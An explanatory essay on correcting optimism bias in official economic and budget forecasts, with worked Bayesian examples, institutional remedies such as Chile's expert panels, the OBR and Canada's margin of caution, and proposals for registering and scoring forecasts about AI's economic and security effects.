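Suppose a finance ministry's growth forecasts have been 0.8 percentage points too high on average, with a standard error of 0.4, and it now forecasts 3.0%. Subtracting the full 0.8 would usually be too much, because a measured bias is partly luck. Ministries whose records include a bad crisis will look more biased than they are, and those records also attract the attention.

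The remedy is to combine the record with what the reader would have believed without it, which statisticians call a prior. Suppose the reader thinks that ministries are on average unbiased, and that about two-thirds of them have a true bias between −0.5 and +0.5 points. That is a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best estimate of the ministry's bias is then

measured bias × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + standard error²)

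= 0.8 × 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.4²)

= 0.8 × 0.61 = 0.49

So the reader should subtract about 0.5 and plan on growth of 2.5%. The correction depends heavily on how precise the record is.

| Standard error of the measured bias | Share of the bias to subtract | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86% | 0.7 points |
| 0.4 | 61% | 0.5 points |
| 0.8 | 28% | 0.2 points |

The prior needn't be centred on zero. If the reader has good evidence that finance ministries are typically 0.3 points too optimistic, the estimate moves from 0.3 towards 0.8 by the same 61%, which gives a correction of 0.6 points.

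The White House's table of forecast errors since 2002 shows what can go wrong. Its row for growth over six years, which is evidently mislabeled, gives an average error of 1.3 points for the White House and 0.9 for the CBO. The years since 2002 contain only about four separate six-year periods, so both standard errors are around 0.4. The formula would reduce the White House forecast from 3.0% to about 2.2% and the CBO's from 1.8% to about 1.25%.

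The second result is hard to believe. The financial crisis and the slow recovery caused much of the error in those years, and nearly every forecaster missed them. In the longer record, going back to 1979, the CBO's five-year forecasts were only 0.2 points too high, and the White House's were 0.5 points too high. A correction based on that record would take about 0.1 points off the CBO forecast and 0.3 or 0.4 off the White House's.

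That adjustment lowers the White House forecast to around 2.6%, still well above the other official forecasts. Adjusting for past bias corrects only for the usual amount of optimism, and this forecast is much further from the CBO's than usual, so the rest of the correction has to come from comparing it with other forecasts.

Readers should also check whether the forecaster has already corrected for its past bias. The OBR cut its productivity assumption in November 2025 because earlier ones had been too high, so a reader who subtracts the old bias from the new forecast would be correcting the same error twice.

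### When to widen the range instead

A reader should shift a forecast when there is evidence about the direction of the error, and widen the range when there is evidence only that the error could be large. In the same White House table, the root mean square error of the CBO's six-year growth forecasts, a measure of the typical miss, is 1.2 points, so a range that covers about two-thirds of outcomes should extend roughly that far on either side. The remaining uncertainty about the size of the bias adds little to this range. With the invented ministry's figures, that uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and combining it with a typical miss of 1.2 points gives 1.24.

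AI is a stronger reason to widen the range, because it could lead to distinct outcomes rather than small variations on one. Suppose there is an 85% chance that growth will be about 2% and a 15% chance that it will be about 4%. The average is 2.3%, which matches neither outcome. A finance ministry that raised its forecast to 2.3% and spent the extra revenue would usually run short of money. It would do better to base its budget on 2% growth and decide in advance what to do if growth reached 4%.

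The choice also depends on the decision. Someone budgeting over many years needs the average, but someone who has to avoid running out of money in any one year needs the range.

### Correcting each part separately

Adjusting an AI forecast the way one would adjust a growth forecast can move it in the wrong direction. Medium-term growth forecasts have usually been too high, while forecasts of AI capabilities have often predicted slower progress than occurred. A growth forecast that includes the effects of AI is subject to both errors.

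A reader can adjust the CBO's 1.8% growth forecast better by first separating AI's contribution from the rest. In this example, that contribution is 0.4 points, close to the middle of the IMF's range. A reader who knows only that official growth forecasts lean high might skip this step, subtract 0.1 points from the total and get 1.7%.

| Part of the forecast | CBO | Likely lean | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
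| Growth without AI | 1.7% | Slightly too high | 1.6% |
| Contribution of AI | 0.1 points | Too low | 0.4 points |
| Total | 1.8% | | 2.0% |

Averaging this figure and the survey's 2.5% gives a planning forecast of about 2¼% a year. The evidence doesn't support more precision. The White House's 3.0% is well within the plausible range, but it is a poor central estimate for anyone who would have to borrow if growth fell short.

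Adjusting a forecast in the wrong direction does more damage when the forecast is about harm. Suppose a security agency expects AI to make 100 serious cyberattacks possible next year, and a hospital lowers this to 80 because official forecasts tend to be too high. The hospital learned this from growth forecasts, where a high number is good news, but a high number of attacks is bad news. If the agency underestimated the pace of AI, the hospital should have raised the estimate.

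## How institutions can reduce the bias

Readers can correct for bias in a published forecast, but governments can also prevent some of it. Most of the remedies they have tried take control of a forecast away from the people who benefit from it. This reduces political optimism but does little about mistakes that independent forecasters share. Governments have barely begun to apply these remedies to forecasts about AI.

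### Chile's expert panels

Chile's government sets a target for its structural balance. This is an estimate of what the budget balance would be if output were on trend and copper, the country's main export, sold at its long-run price. Suppose a high copper price brings in extra revenue worth 2% of GDP. The government should save it, because the structural balance excludes temporary gains. But a minister who could declare half of the price rise permanent could spend another 1% of GDP and still meet the target.

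Outside experts therefore supply both assumptions. Every year the finance ministry convenes one panel on the trend in output outside mining and another on the copper price. For the 2026 budget, the panels first met on 21 July 2025 and had until 14 August to submit estimates (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2025). In one round on trend output, the budget office consulted 25 people and listed their names, but kept their answers anonymous (Dipres minutes). A July 2026 decree requires the ministry to use a public method to calculate the final figures from the experts' projections (Diario Oficial, 2026). A minister who wanted a higher trend would have to influence many people without knowing who had given which answer.

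Frankel's 2011 study found no optimism in Chile's budget forecasts. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) suggests that the lack of optimism helped Chile run a surplus in the boom of 2000–08, when many other countries did not. But copper prices rose steeply in those years, so Chile's budgets would have turned out better than forecast under almost any system.

The recent record is worse. The table shows the structural balance as a percentage of GDP. It comes from Torres (2026), an academic at Chile's Universidad San Sebastián.

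| Year | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −3.9 | +0.5 |
| 2023 | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| 2024 | −1.9 | −3.3 |
| 2025 | −1.6 (originally −1.1) | −3.7 |

Torres points to systematic overestimation of revenue, which Chile's fiscal council had repeatedly warned about. The Ministerio de Hacienda counts the 2023 target as met, but acknowledges that in 2024 revenue fell short of the approved budget and spending was lower than planned.

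Optimism can return through any number that the expert panels don't set. The panels set the trend and the copper price, but the ministry still forecasts how much tax it will collect. The Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, created in 2019, analyses the ministry's estimates, according to its *Informe semestral sobre el ejercicio de sus funciones y atribuciones* (2026), but the ministry can go ahead without the council's agreement.

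### Fiscal councils

A fiscal council that makes the whole official forecast closes that gap. Among rich OECD countries, only Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands have one, according to Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*. The arrangements differ among the three. The Dutch government takes its growth, unemployment and interest-rate forecasts from its council, the CPB, but makes its own budget forecast, which the public can compare with the CPB's (UK Parliament evidence).

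The cross-country evidence is encouraging but weak. In 2019 the economists Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues found that countries with a fiscal council had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, but they called this evidence tentative. Governments that create a council may already want honest forecasts, so their forecasts might have improved without one. Euro countries offer a fairer test because EU law has required them to use independent economic forecasts since 2013. But the euro crisis was also ending around then, and forecasts made in a recovery tend to look better.

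In Britain, the OBR took over official forecasting from the Treasury, so forecasts from before and after the change can be compared. According to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the OBR found that its forecasts of GDP and borrowing have typically been more accurate than the Treasury's were. But the OBR made this comparison itself, and the two bodies faced different shocks. The comparison is also of accuracy, so it doesn't show how much optimism the change removed.

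Having a body outside the national government make the forecasts is not enough to prevent bias. Frankel and Schreger cite research by Merola and Pérez, who found that the European Commission's budget forecasts were no better than those of national governments and were subject to similar political influences. The Commission had to negotiate with the governments whose budgets it was forecasting, much as the IMF does with borrowers.

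A council's staff and funding also need protection. In Britain, a committee of MPs must consent before the government can appoint or dismiss a member of the OBR's leadership, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). But the OBR must negotiate its funding from the Treasury's own allocation. Curtice and colleagues would separate the OBR's funding from the Treasury's. They would also add members to the OBR's three-person committee, since the average council board has six. The CPB has about three times as many staff as the OBR. The OBR overestimated productivity for years, with no obvious political cause. None of these measures would have prevented that, although a larger committee might have questioned the estimates sooner.

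### Private forecasts

A cheaper remedy is to base the budget on forecasts that banks and research firms already publish. Frankel and Schreger tested this by comparing government forecasts for 31 countries with private ones made within three months of them, mostly from the 1990s to 2012. The table gives the average errors, in percentage points for growth and as a percentage of GDP for the budget balance. Positive numbers mean the forecasts were too optimistic.

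| Forecast | Government | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, one year ahead | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Budget balance, two years ahead | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Growth, one year ahead | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Growth, two years ahead | +1.15 | +1.0 |

Governments were significantly more optimistic than private forecasters in every row except the first. The financial crisis can't explain this gap, because neither group foresaw it. But the gap is small. Switching to private forecasts would have removed about a quarter of the optimism in two-year budget forecasts and only a seventh in two-year growth forecasts.

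The disagreement between the two is useful as a warning. For budgets one year ahead, the fitted line was

government's error = −0.05 + 0.93 × (government forecast − private forecast)

If a government forecasts a deficit of 2% of GDP and private forecasters expect 3%, the line predicts an error of 0.88 points, or a deficit of about 2.9%, which is nearly what the private forecasters expect. For forecasts two years ahead, the slope falls to 0.61, and the gap between the government and private forecasts explains only 4% of the variation in errors. When Frankel and Schreger allowed for permanent differences between countries, the two-year slope halved and was no longer statistically significant. The gap is therefore more useful for identifying optimistic governments than for identifying the years when a given government is unusually optimistic.

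The clearest result concerns the EU's deficit limit of 3% of GDP. Before the crisis, euro governments rarely forecast a deficit just above the limit, while private forecasters often did. Actual deficits showed no similar drop just above 3%. This is strong evidence that governments were adjusting their forecasts to comply with the rule, because governments that only wanted to look good would have had no reason to stop exactly there.

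Private forecasters had nothing to gain by skewing their forecasts because those forecasts didn't determine the budget. If they did, a bank that sells the government's bonds might make its forecasts more optimistic. Averaging many forecasts limits how much any one bank can influence the result, but it doesn't help when the forecasters all copy each other.

### Canada's margin of caution

In 1994, after years of underestimating deficits, Canada's finance department began to base its budgets on assumptions more pessimistic than the average of private forecasts. It also set aside a reserve, usually about C$3 billion a year, which ministers were not supposed to spend on new programmes. If the reserve was not needed, it went towards reducing the national debt.

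Frankel and Schreger note that Canada's forecasts have been too pessimistic on average, and think independent forecasts may be the reason. The margin is a more direct explanation, since it makes forecasts pessimistic by design.

How large a margin should be depends on how often the government is willing to miss its target. Suppose errors in its budget forecast follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5% of GDP. To miss only one year in five, it needs a margin of

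0.84 × 1.5 = 1.3% of GDP

Small reserves give little protection against missing a target, even though they look prudent. A margin of 0.3% of GDP, roughly what C$3 billion was worth in Canada around 2000, would reduce the chance of a miss only from 50% to 42%.

Large safety margins in budget forecasts can create distrust. Canada's surpluses around 2000 kept exceeding its forecasts, and critics complained that the government was hiding money from Parliament and then spending it at the end of the year. A minister can also cancel a margin when it becomes inconvenient. Canada's 2016 budget allowed C$6 billion a year for bad luck, and the government dropped the allowance that autumn. It is safer to publish the central forecast and the margin separately, so that everyone can see when either one changes.

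### British uplifts for optimism

The British Treasury has required a similar correction for public projects since 2003. Departments must raise their early cost estimates by a percentage based on how far past projects overran. The recommended upper limits are 24% for ordinary buildings, 66% for unusual civil engineering and 200% for equipment and development projects, which include software. A department can reduce the percentage as it shows that it has dealt with the causes of past overruns.

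One of the first uses of this method was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh, which the promoters expected to cost £255 million before any allowance for risk. Past rail projects suggested that the budget needed to be 57% higher to have an 80% chance of being enough, so consultants raised the estimate to £400 million. The city later built a shorter network to a different plan. It cost £776 million against a budget of £545 million, so a realistic early estimate did not prevent later ones from being too low.

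The method has the great advantage that nobody needs to prove why earlier projects went wrong. But promoters can respond by starting from a lower figure or claiming too early that they have dealt with the risks. Contractors who know about the extra money also have less reason to save it.

### A legal duty to look back

All these remedies apply before publication. A 2011 British law also requires the OBR to assess every year how accurate its past forecasts were. The OBR publishes the results and the data behind them, so outsiders can check its conclusions.

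The duty has led the OBR to change some of its methods. For example, after underestimating how long the 2022 energy shock would raise inflation, the OBR changed its assumption about how much energy prices affect other prices. It made this change before another energy shock occurred.

Yet the OBR published these evaluations for years while its productivity forecasts stayed too high. Forecasters can always attribute one year's errors to a shock, and often they will be right. A persistent bias shows up only when someone examines the errors from many years together, as the OBR did in a 2023 paper on its whole record. The OBR also evaluates its own forecasts. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office is a better model in this respect, because the economists who judge the forecasts didn't make them.

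### Pressure on the OBR in 2025

In the summer of 2025 the OBR reviewed its productivity forecast. Stewart (2025), in *Treasury pressing OBR over growth plan amid tension over downgrade*, reported that the expected cut would leave the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, £20 billion short. The Treasury was pressing the OBR to count the benefits of the government's growth policies. One Labour insider complained that cutting the forecast in 2023 might have made the previous government's pre-election tax cuts unaffordable.

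That complaint is reasonable, because when a forecaster corrects an old error late, whoever is in office has to deal with the consequences. Asking the OBR to count new policies is also legitimate, since that is part of its job. It would be improper only if ministers asked for a particular answer, and there is no public evidence that they did.

The argument then moved into the newspapers. On 31 October the OBR gave Reeves its final forecast before new measures, which showed her meeting her main budget rule by about £4 billion. On 13 November, according to City AM's *OBR chief hits out at ‘misconceptions’ in Treasury briefings*, government sources told Bloomberg that an "improved fiscal forecast" had allowed the government to drop a plan to break a manifesto promise. David Miles of the OBR told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that there had been no such improvement in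 those two weeks. Other reports suggested that the OBR had picked a favourable period for measuring interest rates, but it had chosen the period in July.

The OBR felt unable to correct any of this before the budget. Afterwards, it published its earlier drafts to show how little they had changed. The Treasury agreed to the publication on the understanding that it would not become routine.

Despite the pressure, the OBR cut its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from 1¼% to 1.0% a year. The IFS (2025), an independent research institute, had expected a cut of only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Outsiders can't know whether the OBR would have cut further without the pressure. The IFS expected total factor productivity to be growing by just 0.4% a year in 2030, half the rate in the OBR's new forecast.

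Critics thought the cut was premature. IPPR calculated that each 0.1-point cut to productivity growth would cost the budget about £8.7 billion in 2029–30, so a 0.5-point cut would force tax rises or spending cuts of about £44 billion. It argued that such a consequential decision needed strong evidence and that the available data were poor. The OBR also hadn't yet assessed several policies that might raise growth, such as planning reform, and public investment was at its highest sustained rate since the 1980s. Economists at Pantheon Macroeconomics used tax records to estimate that productivity grew 2.1% in the year to mid-2025, and thought a cut of more than 0.1 points would be too pessimistic (City AM).

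The point about data was good, and this year's large revisions to hours worked have strengthened it. The point about consequences is weaker, because a forecaster that demands more evidence for a costly revision than for a welcome one will tend to be too optimistic. A government that doubts a downgrade can raise taxes slowly, or leave itself a bigger margin, without asking the forecaster to wait.

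Later data don't show clearly who was right. Pittaway and Hunsaker (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook*, estimate from tax records that output per hour grew by 1.1% a year in the two years to mid-2026, which is between the old assumption and the new one. They describe the OBR's outlook as in line with reality "for arguably the first time ever", but the official labour survey still implies that productivity fell.

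Some of the OBR's practices have since changed. For the October 2026 budget, the Treasury asked to see only one forecast that excludes new measures, instead of several drafts, which leaves less to argue over or leak. The OBR also publishes a log of its contacts with ministers and their advisers. Curtice and colleagues would go further and have the OBR publish the pre-measures forecast before the budget, as the CPB does, so that nobody could brief journalists selectively about it.

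### What the remedies would require for AI

An AI forecast has to be scorable before any of these remedies can work on it. A public register would need, for each forecast, an exact question, a date, a probability, the data that will settle it and any policy that it assumes. These entries are invented:

| Question | What settles it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least half of British firms report using AI in September 2028? | The official business survey | 65% |
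| Will output per worker in finance grow by more than 2% a year from 2026 to 2029? | National statistics, first published figures | 40% |
| Will untrained people using AI complete a set laboratory task by the end of 2027? | A controlled trial with published rules | 25% |

The register should keep old entries when the forecaster revises a forecast, so that readers can follow the changes. It should also include questions that can be answered within a year or two, such as those about AI adoption and growth by industry, because AI's own contribution to growth may never be directly observable.

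Some bodies already do parts of this. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Remedy | Already done | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dated probabilities | Britain's NCSC gives them for many cyber threats | The IMF's range for AI and growth has no probabilities, and the International AI Safety Report mostly avoids them |
| Public register | The NCSC's assessments are public | No government or international body appears to keep a register of AI forecasts |
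| Outside scoring | The IMF's evaluators review its economic forecasts | No official body appears to score AI forecasts made by another |
| Separate forecaster | The OBR and the CBO forecast AI's effect on growth | Britain's technology ministry handles both AI safety and adoption |

Britain comes closest to publishing probabilities for events by set dates. In 2020 its government also set up Cosmic Bazaar, an internal platform where officials forecast the answers to questions with set dates, but the public couldn't see the results. Publishing even a selection of such forecasts after the dates had passed would be an easy first step.

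A national auditor could score the forecasts. Britain's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office already report to legislators, not to the ministries they examine. They may lack technical expertise, but scoring a well-written question requires very little. Writing the questions requires more, and the auditor could consult a panel of outside experts for that, as Chile does.

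Separating forecasting from promotion is hard in AI because the people who promote it often know the most about it. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility has a legal right to government information, so it can question departments without belonging to them. A body that makes forecasts about AI would need the same right, as well as access to data held by companies, such as how customers use their models and how well unreleased models perform. Otherwise it would depend on whatever the companies chose to share.

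The other remedies need some adapting. An anonymous panel could estimate each input to the growth calculation, such as how many firms will adopt AI, but economists alone might share the same outdated view of the technology. To allow a margin of caution, a finance ministry should plan for smaller gains than it expects, while a security agency should plan for faster attackers. Both should start from the same published forecast of AI progress, or each will change the forecast to suit its own needs.

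Uplifts could apply immediately to claimed savings. If a department expects a £50 million AI system to save £100 million, adding the Treasury's maximum uplift of 200% would raise the cost to £150 million and turn a £50 million gain into a £50 million loss. That uplift may be too high for tools that a department can rent, so the government would need to record how its first AI projects turn out and revise the percentage.

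### Would scoring make forecasters timid?

The Brier score, which squares the gap between probability and outcome, doesn't reward hedging by itself. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but publishes q, the expected score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 if they say 50% to be safe.

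Forecasters get better scores on easy questions, which helped the British forecasts to 2025. An honest forecaster expects a score of about 0.02 on an event with a 97.5% chance and 0.25 on one with an even chance, where lower is better. Someone other than the agency should therefore set the questions, and scorers should compare agencies only on questions that all of them answered.

Concern for their reputations may still make officials timid, because a minister will remember a failed prediction that made the front page and forget the many that came true. It helps to publish the whole record of predictions together and to judge it only after several years. These measures probably won't remove the problem, because an official is easier to forgive for a mistake that everyone else made too.

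### Alarm, secrecy and commercial interests

Governments already publish frightening probabilities without much sign of panic. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register put the chance of a pandemic within five years at 5% to 25%. It listed AI as a longer-term risk but gave no probability. A number can even calm readers, who may imagine that something is likely if they are told only that it "could" happen.

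A more serious concern is that publishing a forecast could help attackers. Criminals learn little from a forecast that hospitals face a 30% chance of a major attack, but they can use one that names a weak piece of equipment to choose a target. Agencies can keep such forecasts secret and still have them scored. An agency could deposit the text with an auditor, or publish a digital fingerprint, which is a code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone altered it. When the danger has passed, the agency publishes the document and anyone can check it against the code. The agency should add some random text to the document before making the fingerprint, or outsiders could work out a short forecast by trying every likely wording.

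Institutions need to be more careful with private forecasts of AI than with those of budgets, because the firms that know most about future models also sell them. Their forecasts could be wrong in either direction, since these firms may exaggerate progress to attract investors, play down harms to avoid regulation, or stress dangers to justify rules their smaller rivals can't afford.

AI companies have the best information available, and officials can use their test results without adopting their predictions. Officials can also publish each forecaster's financial interests and use the median forecast instead of the average. Suppose four independent forecasters expect AI to add 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 points to annual growth, and a company expects 3 points. The average is 0.8 and the median is 0.3. Using the median would be a mistake if only the company were right, so officials should keep its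 forecast on record too. If the company's record turns out better than everyone else's, they should give its next forecast more weight.
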